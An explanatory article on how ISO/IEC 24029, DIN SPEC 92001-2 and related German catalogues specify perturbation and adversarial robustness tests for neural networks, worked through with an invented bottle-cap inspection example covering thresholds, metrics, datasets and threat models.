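# Perturbation testing requirements in AI robustness standards and assessment catalogues

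## Perturbation tests and the documents that ask for them

A perturbation test measures how well an artificial intelligence system keeps performing when a tester alters its inputs in a controlled way. The tester runs the system on unaltered data, runs it again on the same data with a defined change, called a perturbation, and compares the results. The perturbation may be added noise, blur or typing errors, for example. Engineers use such tests mainly on neural networks, because small disturbances in the input can cause serious errors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of image noise.

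Since 2020, several international and German bodies have published documents on perturbation tests. Anyone using these documents needs to know who chooses the perturbations, their strength and the pass mark, because those choices can determine the result before the test begins.

### A small example

Suppose a factory photographs bottle caps, and a neural network sorts the photographs into sound and cracked. (The figures that follow are invented.) The provider, meaning the organisation that develops or offers the system, has 2,000 labelled photographs, 100 of them of cracked caps. The network labels 97% of the 2,000 correctly. The factory's cameras are old, so the provider tests for sensor noise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, it adds to every pixel a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The network then labels 96% of the photographs correctly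 at σ = 5, 94% at σ = 10 and 85% at σ = 20. The usual measure is the performance drop:

performance drop = performance on unaltered data − performance on perturbed data

Here the drops are 1, 3 and 12 percentage points at σ = 5, 10 and 20. The provider had set a pass/fail threshold of 5 points before the test. The network therefore passes at σ = 5 and σ = 10 but fails at σ = 20, so the verdict depends on whether the plan should have included σ = 20.

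Even this test requires seven decisions. Most of them appear in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing robustness (ISO/IEC, 2025).

- The domain of use is the bounded set of inputs and conditions that the system has to handle. For the caps it might cover certain colours, camera distances and lighting. Perturbations can lie inside or outside it: for a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, ISO/IEC place a poor microphone inside the domain and Austrian German outside.
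- A perturbation family is one kind of perturbation that a tester can apply at different strengths. Sensor noise is a family, and so is the motion blur that a fast conveyor belt causes.
- The severity level is the strength, given as a parameter value (σ = 10) or as a numbered step. Measurements of the factory's own cameras could justify σ = 10. Nothing in the example so far justifies σ = 20, or justifies leaving it out.
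- Combinations matter because a photograph can be noisy and blurred at once. Four families at three levels each make 12 single tests, but 243 combinations of two or more families. In the draft, ISO/IEC require tests of "meaningful" combinations, and somebody has to say which those are.
- The test data should be independent of the training data and representative of the domain. Using the same 2,000 photographs at every severity level ensures that only the noise differs.
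- The metric can hide a failure. Say the network misses 10 of the 100 cracked caps on unaltered photographs and 50 of them at σ = 10. Overall accuracy can still fall by only 3 points, a pass, while the detection of cracks falls from 90% to 50%. A tester can also count how often the label changes under perturbation, which needs no correct labels.
- The threshold has to come before the results, or the provider can fit it to whatever the network achieved.

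These decisions are necessary because robustness in general is too broad to test. In the technical report that opens the same series, ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which no finite dataset can represent. They also reject the goal of making a network robust to inputs unlike its training data as too vague, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the input.

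### Corruption and adversarial robustness

The abstract in *DIN SPEC 92001-2*, an OECD entry in a catalogue of AI tools, distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness concerns naturally occurring noise and outliers, while adversarial robustness concerns perturbations mathematically optimised to make the model fail.

The noise test on the bottle caps is a corruption test. The tester draws the noise at random without looking at the network, so the same altered photographs can be used to test any other classifier, and the result is an average over many draws. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for a perturbation δ for each photograph that changes the network's output label, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The limit ε serves as the severity level. A network that is robust to a lot of random noise can still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation,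 because random noise seldom matches the particular pattern to which the network is sensitive.

A pass in an adversarial test is also harder to interpret. It means that one search method, with a certain amount of computing time, found no damaging change, and a better search might find one. A test plan therefore has to name the attack as well as the maximum size of the change.

A provider cannot tell from the word "robustness" alone which of these tests a document requires. The ISO/IEC draft treats adversarial robustness as part of robustness inside the domain of use, and it lists both adversarial examples and Gaussian noise as ways to produce a performance drop.

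### Formal proofs and field trials

ISO and IEC classify methods for assessing robustness as statistical, formal or empirical. Perturbation tests of the kind described here are statistical. The tester computes a metric on a specified dataset, and another tester with the same data can reproduce the result.

Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a region. For one photograph of a cap, the property might be that changing each pixel by up to two brightness steps never alters the label. The attempt can end in a proof, in a counterexample or, according to the overview of ISO/IEC (2023), inconclusively. A proof covers altered photographs that no tester would have thought to generate. A noise test only samples, and ISO/IEC state that the inputs tried are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. However, formal methods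 require someone to first express the perturbation as a mathematical region, and for large networks the prover usually has to approximate.

A field trial, one of the empirical methods, puts a new system into the situations it was built for, sometimes with a restricted group of users. The factory might run the cap sorter on the line for a month. A trial can expose conditions that nobody had listed, but nobody controls how severe they are, and the bearing that shakes the camera when worn may not wear out that month. The factory also has no unaltered copy of each photograph to compare against, so it can't calculate a drop in performance. Because empirical methods involve subjective judgement and others cannot always reproduce them, ISO/IEC say they usually need to be combined with statistical ones.

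### The documents and their force

The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes from a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its parts differ in status. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview for people who assess neural networks, is a technical report, a type of document ISO uses to provide information rather than requirements. The first edition, ISO/IEC (2021), is still the published one, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in December 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records.

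ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a full International Standard, a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity. It covers formal methods and relates to perturbation tests mostly through the concept of a domain, which the draft of Part 3 also uses.

Part 3, which matters most for perturbation tests, is still a Draft International Standard (DIS), dated December 2025. It is addressed to organisations that assess neural networks by statistical methods. According to the ISO/IEC project record, voting closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed the draft as under development in June. The draft carries a warning that its text can change and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. A provider can reasonably plan with it, but the plan should give the date of the draft, and somebody should check the final text for changes.

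DIN SPEC 92001-2 is a specification on AI robustness for developers and users of AI in all sectors. DIN, the German standards institute, published it through a quicker process than the one for national standards. Under the rules of DIN (2024), a temporary consortium of at least three organisations can write a DIN SPEC. The members need not represent different interests, they decide by simple majority, and they may skip a public draft. DIN's *Today's idea. Tomorrow's standard* advertises the lack of a consensus requirement as an advantage. DIN's *Robust AI* names some twenty participants in the consortium for DIN SPEC 92001-2, including Bosch, Microsoft and the testing company TÜV Süd, and reports that the specification contains 53 technical requirements in priority categories.

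DIN (2020) published this edition of the specification in December 2020 and still marked it as current in March 2026. Each edition of a DIN SPEC lasts at most six years, after which DIN and the consortium must revise it, withdraw it or use it as the basis for a proposed standard. If DIN applies that rule here, the 2020 edition expires in December 2026. A contract that cites the specification should therefore name the edition.

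The issuer of an audit catalogue writes the criteria without going through a standards body, and an auditor or another assessor checks a system against them. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) in 2021 for cloud providers, their auditors and their customers. It extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, use of AIC4 is voluntary, there is no certification procedure, and BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria and methods continues.

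Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, published its AI Assessment Catalog in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote it as a guideline for developers and a procedure for assessors and auditors. Robustness is one of the risk areas it covers under reliability. Because the catalog is a research institute's guideline, it is not binding in itself.

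The relevant documents for road vehicles are ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, on safety and artificial intelligence, and ISO/TS 5083 of 2025, on the safety of automated driving systems. Both are for companies that develop vehicles and their components. Automotive engineers use the term "operational design domain", rather than "domain of use", for the conditions in which an automated driving function has to operate. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to meet urgent market needs and limits to six years. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, which ISO uses while a subject is still developing or when a full standard cannot be agreed. DIN also calls the route to a DIN SPEC its "PAS procedure", but a DIN SPEC needs only a majority of the consortium, whereas an ISO PAS requires consensus in a working group or an outside organisation.

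None of these documents binds anyone merely because it exists. A provider comes under one by claiming to follow it or by signing a contract that cites it, and a law can add weight to a standard, as the EU AI Act does for standards written in its support. Only then do the verbs matter. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in the newsletter of KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, tabulate their meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement from which the reader may not deviate, "should" recommends one possibility among several, and "can" only states that something is possible. ("May" gives permission.)

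Under the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3, a provider *shall* justify its thresholds in the documentation, but only *should* supply a formal description of the types and intensity of the perturbations, with a justification. Gaussian noise and weather conditions are only examples of what a perturbation *can* be, so leaving both out of a test plan does not in itself break a rule.

### Provider and assessor

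The provider usually chooses the perturbations and runs the test. The assessor, a person or body inside or outside the provider, judges the evidence against a document. The names for these parties vary. ISO/IEC refers to "the organization", DIN to developers and operators, and BSI to cloud providers and auditors. A test parameter is an open choice if the document leaves it to one of these parties.

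An audit under AIC4 divides the roles among separate parties. The cloud provider analyses the effects a lack of robustness would have and puts safeguards in place. An auditor examines them and writes a report. BSI neither selects the auditor nor sees the report, and it warns customers that a report alone does not make a service robust enough for their purpose. Customers have to judge that for themselves, and they bear the remaining risk. BSI also calls it an open question how far robustness can be audited.

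At the other extreme, one company can fill both roles. Under the draft of Part 3, a system counts as robust for the property being tested if its measured drop is below the threshold. If the bottle-cap provider had set the threshold at 15 points instead of 5, its network would have passed at every noise level, and an assessor could have objected only to the provider's reasons for choosing 15.

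## Planning a test under the ISO/IEC 24029 series

Two parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series matter most to a provider planning a perturbation test. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, describes the process from setting a robustness goal to reaching a decision, but sets no requirements. The draft of Part 3, dated December 2025, turns much of that process into requirements. Neither part prescribes a perturbation family, a severity level or a pass mark, so the provider has to choose and justify all three.

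### Part 1: from a goal to a decision

The workflow has six steps. The provider states the robustness goals, plans the tests, conducts them, analyses the outcomes, interprets the results and decides whether the system has met its objective.

In the first step, the provider chooses the goals and metrics, which together form the decision criteria. Other interested parties can be asked to approve these criteria. In the bottle-cap factory, the goal might be that the network still finds cracked caps when an old camera adds noise, and the metric might be the share of cracked caps it finds. ISO/IEC want goals specific enough to test, but their own example of a well-defined goal doesn't specify a perturbation family, severity level or threshold. It requires the network to be robust to inputs that are unlike its training data but come from the same domain. These inputs may be physically realisable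 or hypothetical, and the metrics come from the report's list.

In the second step, the provider writes a testing protocol, which sets out the rationale, objectives, design, methods and record-keeping of the tests. ISO/IEC refer to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, a standard for trials of medical devices, for the details. Investigators in such trials normally decide how to measure success before they see any results, and this practice would also suit robustness tests.

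The last step is less strict. If the system misses its objective, the provider works out why and returns to an earlier step, where it can add goals, change metrics or re-plan the tests. ISO/IEC intend this to correct deficiencies, but a provider could also use it to replace a metric the network failed with one it passes. Only dated versions of the protocol would reveal the swap.

ISO/IEC offer guidance on perturbed data but do not prescribe a procedure. The test dataset should span the input conditions of interest and can come from real measurements or simulation. One possible source is noisy data that the developers did not take into account in the initial training. ISO/IEC acknowledge that no general method exists for judging whether a dataset is relevant, that people often have to decide, and that the same network can get different robustness results on different datasets. Annex A covers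 data perturbation, but it is informative, so it would not be binding even in a full standard.

Much of the report covers metrics. ISO/IEC warn that whole-dataset measures can mislead when classes are unequal in size, and one alternative they list is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for each class. In the earlier case, the network finds 90 of the 100 cracked caps on unaltered photographs and 50 at σ = 10, while overall accuracy falls from 97% to 94%. It correctly labels 1,850 of the 1,900 sound caps without noise and 1,830 with it.

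balanced accuracy on unaltered data = (90% + 97.4%) / 2 = 93.7%

balanced accuracy at σ = 10 = (50% + 96.3%) / 2 = 73.2%

The drop is now 20.5 points instead of 3. With a threshold of 5 points, changing the metric alone turns a pass into a failure.

ISO/IEC count a system as robust if the drop in performance is "sufficiently low", and say that each organisation and situation needs its own goals and metrics.

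### The status of Part 3 and its clause numbers

The draft of Part 3 is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025). National bodies published it for comment on 2 February 2026. The British Standards Institution (2026) lists its version as identical to the international draft, and the Greek standards body (2026) gives 27 March as the end date for comments. The close of voting on 28 April does not mean the draft is approved, and comments from national bodies can still change it.

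Clause titles are safer to cite than clause numbers because the numbering in the public copy is inconsistent. For example, the text under "Inception" refers readers to subclauses 7.2.3 and 7.3.3 for how to set a threshold. In that copy, however, 7.3.3 belongs to a group of methods that have no pass mark, and the rule for performance drops is in 7.1.4.

### Inception: from the domain to the perturbations

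At inception, the provider must specify and document its robustness objectives and metrics, and identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness. ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, a formal description of the perturbations, which should cover their type, intensity and variability.

A provider that ignores the recommendation still has to write most of this down to meet other requirements in the draft. Under "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods", it has to define and document the domain of use and the criteria for the atypical circumstances it considers, so the plan for the cap sorter would have to mention sensor noise. Under "Datasets needed for robustness assessment", it has to document and justify the design choices of its datasets, which on a natural reading include adding noise at σ = 10 and no higher. An assessor could therefore demand a reason for the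 severity level because this requirement is a "shall", even though the clause on inception contains only a "should".

ISO/IEC recommend a top-down approach at this stage, in which the provider breaks the intended domain into parts and derives perturbations from them. For an autonomous vehicle, ISO/IEC divide the environmental conditions into weather, lighting and road conditions. The cap factory could divide its production line into camera, belt and lamps. The camera causes sensor noise, the belt causes motion blur, and the lamps dim with age. Each perturbation also needs a range, which for noise could come from measurements of the installed cameras.

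Part 2 helps with such ranges. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) define a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. These attributes have to be clearly defined, and in a robustness specification they should have bounds. For face detection, the bounds might require a face to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. A domain can be mathematically bounded and still be useless for planning. The set of all 8-bit colour images with n pixels has at most 256³ⁿ members, but it includes images of every subject.

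Part 3 also requires the provider to state whether the test concerns conditions inside or outside the domain. This can depend on the mix of inputs as well as on single inputs. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, the intended domain of a speech recogniser has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in practice 80% of the speakers are male. ISO/IEC treat the change in performance as a question of robustness outside the domain, even though every voice is of a kind the recogniser was built for.

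Some test methods also need a statement of how the output should react. Stability means the output stays the same under the perturbation, which is what the factory wants for the labels "sound" and "cracked". Sensitivity concerns outputs that may vary within a limit. For example, if the network estimated the length of a crack, the provider might accept a change of up to 0.2 mm.

ISO/IEC leave so much to the provider on the grounds that an exhaustive list of ways to specify the circumstances of a test is impossible, because these circumstances depend largely on the use case. This is a plausible argument against a complete list, since power line noise matters in an electrocardiogram but hardly ever in a photograph. ISO/IEC could still have required a short list of perturbation families for each type of data and let providers omit a family for a stated reason. The draft already gives examples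 that could form such lists: lighting and weather for images, accents and background noise for speech, and sensor degradation for connected devices.

### Design and development: from the data to the domain

A top-down analysis covers only the perturbations that somebody thinks of. The bottom-up approach starts with perturbations observed in real data, such as reports of failures in the field, and uses them to improve the description of the domain. ISO/IEC regard this approach as typical of the design and development stage. For example, the first photographs from the cap factory might show condensation on the lens every Monday morning, which the top-down analysis had not identified. If the condensation is a new risk, the provider has to define a threshold for it and justify the threshold in the documentation.

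At the same stage, the provider has to describe its data in enough detail to define the assessment and the thresholds. ISO/IEC suggest describing attributes such as nominal ranges, expected distributions, missing values and noise.

The provider can also adjust risks and domain definitions "to better reflect the development of the system", which can make a test harder or easier. After finding condensation, the provider may widen the domain to include it. After poor results on old cameras, the provider may narrow the domain to cameras less than five years old, which removes σ = 20 from the plan. The narrower domain is justified if the factory replaces its cameras at that age. But ISO/IEC explicitly require a record of how the domain has changed only at re-evaluation, long after the first test. A careful provider would keep the old definition and the reason for the change on file from the start.

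### Verification and validation: single perturbations and combinations

During verification and validation, the provider has to consider each perturbation separately whenever possible and measure the drop in performance by comparing results with and without it. The provider also has to evaluate meaningful combinations. Suppose noise alone lowers the cap sorter's performance by 3 points and blur alone lowers it by 2, but both together lower it by 9. With a threshold of 5 points, the network passes both single tests but fails the combined one.

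ISO/IEC do not define "meaningful". One sensible criterion is whether the perturbations have a common cause. In dim light, a camera may both amplify its signal, which adds noise, and lengthen its exposure, which adds blur, so noise and blur are likely to occur together on the factory line. The draft also does not specify whether a combination needs its own threshold, so testers should decide this in the plan before the test.

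The provider may divide the data into regions, but it must justify the division to avoid skewing the result and evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. A single average can hide a weak region. If 200 of the 2,000 photographs show dark caps, a drop of 20 points on those photographs and about 1 point on the rest averages to a drop of about 3 points overall. ISO/IEC give an example of a harmless division, in which a tester adds Gaussian noise to one copy of a dataset and uniform noise to another.

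The test data have to cover the domain as far as possible. The provider should also take care to keep them independent of the training data "as far as is reasonably practical", which is a weaker requirement. In the factory, two photographs of the same cap taken a second apart should not be split between the training and test data.

### The performance-drop test and the failure-rate test

The draft has two main rules for passing a test, both headed "Thresholding process". Both require the provider to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice.

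In the performance-drop test, used in the bottle-cap example, the system passes if its performance drops by less than the threshold. The test normally requires correct labels.

In the failure-rate test, which ISO/IEC call a targeted assessment, each perturbed input passes or fails, and the result is the percentage that fail. The method suits perturbations that engineers understand well enough to model. ISO/IEC take their examples from CheckList, a method for testing language systems that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A tester can swap neighbouring characters in a sentence, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check whether the output changes. For a system that rates sentiment, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that confidence in a positive rating does not fall by more than a set amount. That last test needs a limit on how far confidence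 may fall in a single text and another on how many texts may fail.

For the cap sorter, a photograph fails if noise changes its label. Because there are only two labels, every change makes a correct label wrong or a wrong label correct. The performance drop is the number of labels that become wrong minus the number that become correct, divided by the 2,000 photographs. The failure rate is the sum of those two numbers, also divided by 2,000. The table shows invented results with both thresholds set at 5.

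| Noise | Correct labels turned wrong | Wrong labels turned correct | Performance drop | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 5 | 35 | 15 | 1 point: pass | 2.5%: pass |
| σ = 10 | 80 | 20 | 3 points: pass | 5%: fail |
| σ = 20 | 260 | 20 | 12 points: fail | 14%: fail |

At σ = 10, the same network on the same photographs passes the performance-drop test but fails the failure-rate test, because its failure rate is exactly 5% and must be below 5%. The 20 chance corrections offset 20 of the new errors in the performance-drop test, but they count as failures in the failure-rate test because the label changed. A threshold chosen for one test therefore needs a new justification before it is used for the other.

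Another weakness of the performance-drop rule is that a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Suppose noise reduces one network's accuracy from 97% to 91% and another's from 90% to 86%. With a threshold of 5 points, the first fails and the second passes, although the first is more accurate both with and without noise. The provider can avoid this by also setting a minimum accuracy on the perturbed data, which the ISO/IEC rule does not require.

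The Part 3 rules do not require a margin for sampling error either. Part 1 mentions an appropriate statistical test for the decision, but under Part 3 the decision depends only on the measured value. For the 2,000 photographs at σ = 10, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 4 points, which is below the threshold of 5. With 200 photographs and the same proportions, it runs from about 0 to 6 points. The network still passes because the measured drop is still 3, but the provider can no longer be confident that the true drop is below the threshold.

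The draft also uses "domain" inconsistently. In the performance-drop rule, ISO/IEC call expected conditions "in-domain" and unexpected ones "out-of-domain", but elsewhere in the draft they count noise from a poor microphone as inside the domain. A plan for the cap sorter should therefore state that both the clean and the noisy photographs belong to the domain of use, and that the drop is the difference in performance between them.

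The draft also covers methods that estimate the probability that a robustness property fails, without the tester specifying the perturbation in advance. The system passes if the probability is below a critical value set beforehand. Plain sampling soon requires many draws. For example, to show with 95% confidence that noise changes the label of one photograph less than once in 10,000 draws, a tester needs about 30,000 draws without a change. The cited methods therefore use special procedures to find rare failures.

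Two other groups of methods, based on separability metrics and on the curvature of the network's output, cannot support a pass on their own because ISO/IEC recommend them for comparing networks, not for absolute assessment. I would also be wary of ISO/IEC's suggestion that low entropy (high confidence across predictions) is a sign of robustness, since a network can be confident and wrong about every cracked cap.

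### Three types of dataset

The provider has to justify its choice of data, and ISO/IEC distinguish three types of dataset. A common dataset is a single collection that represents the domain, such as the 2,000 photographs. A program then applies the perturbation to it. This option is the cheapest and gives full control over severity, but the results can be unrealistic. For example, adding the same amount of random noise to every pixel may imitate a worn sensor badly.

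Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that should differ only in the condition under test. The factory could photograph each cap twice without moving it, once with a new camera and once with an old one. These pairs contain real sensor noise, but somebody has to collect them, and the old camera determines how severe the noise is.

Set-level contrastive data consist of two collections, which can differ in size and come from different sources. For example, one might come from a factory with new cameras and the other from a factory with old ones. ISO/IEC require the condition under test to be the main difference between the collections. This is hard to guarantee, because the factory with old cameras may also have darker halls and different caps, and the measured drop in performance would then include the effects of those differences.

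Whether the test uses paired data or separate collections, the normal data must represent the domain of use. The provider must document how it selected, generated or transformed the data, including any tools and algorithms it used. For added noise, it should record the distribution, the value of σ and the software so that another tester can repeat the test.

### Adversarial testing at a "fixed maximum"

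The two-sentence clause "Measuring adversarial robustness" contains neither "shall" nor "should". According to ISO/IEC, a tester can measure the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". ISO/IEC specify neither a value for the maximum nor a way to measure the size of a perturbation.

The methods they name include the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent. Both use the gradient of the network's error, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect that error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step, changing every pixel by the maximum amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit ε. It usually finds more damaging changes but takes more computing time.

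The choice of method can decide the result as easily as the choice of ε. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the provider allows 15% of photographs to be misclassified. The network passes under the single-step method at ε = 2 brightness steps, with 9% misclassified. Under Projected Gradient Descent, it passes at ε = 1 with 12% but fails at ε = 2 with 31%. All three tests fit the clause. These rates include the 3% of photographs that the network mislabels without any attack, so the plan should report that figure separately.

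The ISO/IEC 24029 series does not make clear whether a provider may omit adversarial testing altogether. It places adversarial robustness inside the domain of use but does not state that every assessment has to include it. Part 1 describes errors on adversarial examples as built-in malfunctions of neural networks, which developers can reduce only to a certain degree. A provider that omits the test should at least explain why nobody would have the motive or the access to manipulate the inputs.

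### After validation

The thresholds still apply after the system has passed. If the factory moves the network to a cheaper processor with lower numerical precision, the provider should check that the network still meets them. During operation, the provider has to collect representative data regularly and verify robustness against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

New photographs from the line have no labels, so someone must label them before the provider can repeat the performance-drop test. The failure-rate test is easier to repeat because the provider can add noise to the new photographs and count how many of the model's predictions change.

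If the network continues to learn, the provider has to test each updated version on both the new and the previous data distributions. A re-evaluation repeats the original validation and the checks made in operation. ISO/IEC also recommend a final assessment when the system is retired, to help design its successor.

### Can a provider fit the threshold to the result?

Under "Inception", ISO/IEC state that the provider shall define thresholds. If it has not done so, it has to set a threshold during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation".

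At inception no network exists, and perhaps nobody knows how much accuracy any network could retain under the noise in question. A threshold chosen then might be impossible to meet, or so low that every network would meet it.

ISO/IEC do not define the baseline. If it means performance on unaltered photographs, the threshold remains independent of the perturbation test. If it can include performance on noisy photographs, the provider can run the whole test during development, see a drop of 12 points at σ = 20, set the threshold at 15 points and then run the official assessment. This would still satisfy the rule that the threshold be set before the assessment.

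Some requirements make this harder. The provider has to justify the threshold in its documentation, and the network's own drop is not among the grounds the rule lists, so "Our network loses 12 points" would be a weak justification. But the provider can look for a better-sounding one after the rehearsal, and the draft does not explicitly require it to disclose earlier runs. Fresh test data would not solve the problem either, because a network that loses about 12 points on one representative sample will probably lose about 12 on the next.

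The draft therefore rules out a threshold chosen after the official measurement but allows one chosen after a rehearsal. A provider can avoid the suspicion that it fitted the threshold to the rehearsal results by deriving the threshold from the customer's needs and recording when it did so and which perturbed tests it had already run. If the factory can tolerate 8% of caps in the wrong bin and the network mislabels 3% without noise, the threshold is 5 percentage points, regardless of the rehearsal results.

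## Meeting the robustness requirements of DIN SPEC 92001-2

In DIN SPEC 92001-2, the perturbation test is one step in a risk management process. The provider should justify its choice of perturbations from the earlier steps, where it identifies what could disturb the system and what harm would follow. The process applies to an "AI module", the part of a software system that consists of AI algorithms. In the bottle-cap factory, the module is the network that labels the photographs and does not include the arm that removes cracked caps.

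The specification is free to download, and anyone who claims to follow it needs the full text. DIN's contents list gives the order of the clauses, and its two-page "case study" summarises the process but contains no test of an actual module. The German version, *Widerstandsfähige KI*, closely matches the case study. None of these documents includes the 53 requirements or their numbers. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) covers 15 standards, including this one, and gives some of its content. A value missing from all these sources may still be in the specification.

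The process has five steps: scope, context and criteria; threat model analysis; likelihood and impact analysis; robustness evaluation; and mitigation. After some general requirements, the specification covers the steps twice, in clause 5.3 for adversarial robustness and in clause 5.4 for corruption robustness. In both clauses, likelihood and impact analysis is the longest part, and robustness evaluation takes up about two pages.

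### Scope, context and criteria

According to DIN, organisations must first develop general requirements for their own AI risks. These would include the factory's tolerance of 8% of caps in the wrong bin and the reason for it. A provider that follows DIN's order of steps therefore has its criteria before it evaluates the network, as under the ISO/IEC threshold rules. DIN's summary does not mention earlier test runs, so a record of them is just as useful here.

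DIN also expects the provider to carry out the steps in digital, simulated or physical environments, depending on where it develops and uses the module. For the caps, a digital test adds noise to stored photographs, a simulated one renders caps as a worn sensor would record them, and a physical one photographs real caps with an old camera. As with the ISO/IEC dataset types, the tester has less control over severity in the more realistic environments.

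### Risk classes and priority categories

The risk classes come from Part 1 of the series, DIN SPEC 92001-1, which DIN (2019) published in April 2019. Part 1 contains a general quality model with three "pillars": functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. A module is high-risk if its use is relevant to safety, security, privacy or ethics. DIN's press release *Ensuring AI quality* states that, for such modules, deviations from the quality requirements are not permissible or need a justification. The recommendations for low-risk modules are less strict.

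In the English case study on Part 1, which has the same title as the press release, deviations "are either permitted or require appropriate justification". The German version, DIN's *KI-Qualität sichern*, has "nicht gestattet oder zu begründen" (not permitted or to be justified). The translator evidently omitted a "not", which can easily mislead English-speaking readers.

A module's risk class depends on how it is used rather than on its technology. DIN gives automatic classification of text and images as an example of a harmless application. The cap sorter also classifies images, but it is high-risk if a cracked cap can injure someone who opens the bottle.

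DIN SPEC 92001-2 suggests that developers and operators sort their own modules into risk categories. They can therefore influence how strictly the specification applies to them, so an assessor should check the risk category before looking at any test results.

The 53 requirements also fall into priority categories, which DIN does not name in its summary. The two consequences in Part 1 suggest that, for a high-risk module, a provider might have to meet every top-priority requirement but could depart from a lower-priority one for a stated reason. This is an inference that the provider should check against the full text. A plan could then list each requirement's number and priority, followed by either the evidence or the reason for leaving it out.

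### Threat models for deliberate attacks

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know about it and what they can change. Without one, a provider has no obvious way to limit its testing, because it could try any attack method on any part of the image at any strength.

Suppose a supplier is paid for every cap the factory accepts and wants cracked caps to pass as sound. The supplier prints the logo on the caps but has no access to the camera or the network. This description already rules out most adversarial tests:

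- The perturbation has to be a change to the printed logo, and it has to work under the factory's lighting and at any angle.
- Only changes from "cracked" to "sound" matter, so the tester needs only the cracked caps.
- The supplier cannot compute gradients, so it could not run Projected Gradient Descent on the factory's network. A tester may still use gradients to look for a worse case than the supplier could find.

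The threat model also affects how the tester should measure the size of a perturbation δ. Attacks on stored image files often have a limit on the largest change to any pixel, while a printed pattern calls for a limit on the number of pixels that change:

largest change: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

number of changed pixels: #{i : δᵢ ≠ 0} ≤ k

If the logo covers 12,000 of the 100,000 pixels in a photograph, its size justifies setting k = 12,000. Within that area, the supplier can use any colour its printer can produce. A bound is harder to justify for an employee who can edit the stored photographs, because nothing physical limits ε. The provider might set ε at the largest change that the staff who inspect the photographs would overlook, but it would have to test which changes they notice.

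A risk analysis can also justify omitting adversarial testing. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) includes a safety case for a track detector that works on camera images. The risk analysis rated the likelihood of someone creating adversarial examples to hijack the system as negligible, so the safety case contains an argument for omitting adversarial robustness instead of a test. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the application has to approve that argument. A provider applying DIN SPEC 92001-2 could document an omission in the same way, although it is unclear from DIN's summary whether the specification allows this.

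Treating attacks as someone else's responsibility is a weaker reason for leaving them out, because a cracked cap injures a customer in the same way whether noise or a manipulated logo got it past the network. According to Wang and colleagues, the specification treats adversarial robustness as a security concern and corruption robustness as a safety issue. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, exclude adversarial robustness from their work on machinery safety for much the same reason. A provider can use this division to decide which department tests for attacks, but someone still has to run the test or explain its absence. A provider that also faces a BSI audit will encounter criteria on attacks there.

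### Threat models for natural corruption

DIN also uses the heading "Threat Model Analysis" for corruption, although sensor noise has no goal and cannot adapt to the network. For corruption, the nearest equivalent to a list of attackers is a list of physical causes. The factory already has such a list from the top-down analysis of its camera, belt and lamps, and could add the chute, which turns the caps, and vibration, which shifts the camera. For the track detector, the operational design domain serves as the list. The safety case requires robustness against "adversarial conditions" specified in that domain. In context, this means adverse natural conditions such as sensor noise, not attacks.

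The available descriptions of DIN SPEC 92001-2 give more detail about corruption than about attacks. Wang and colleagues report that corruption robustness in the specification covers noisy signals and changes in the data distribution, caused, for example, by deteriorating hardware. Corruption robustness includes spatial robustness, the ability to cope with geometric changes such as translation and rotation. The contents list also includes definitions of dataset shift and sample selection bias. The descriptions of attacks mention only mathematically optimised perturbations, without naming a method.

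Dataset shift is hard to cover with a perturbation test. If the factory switches to a supplier with darker caps, the tester has no single parameter like σ to vary, because the new caps may differ in colour, gloss and shape at once. The provider therefore needs photographs of the new caps.

Whether a test belongs under clause 5.3 or 5.4 depends on how the tester picks the perturbation, not on the perturbation family. Rotation is a corruption if the tester draws the angle at random, but adversarial if the tester searches for an angle at which the network fails. Wang and colleagues describe corruption robustness as "optimization-free" for this reason. Suppose the tester photographs each cap at 360 angles and the network mislabels 2% of the photographs. It might still mislabel 30% of the caps at one or more angles. Random draws from these angles would then give an error rate of about 2%, and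 a full search would give 30%. The plan should state how the tester picks the angles, because the two rates can lead to different verdicts on the same network.

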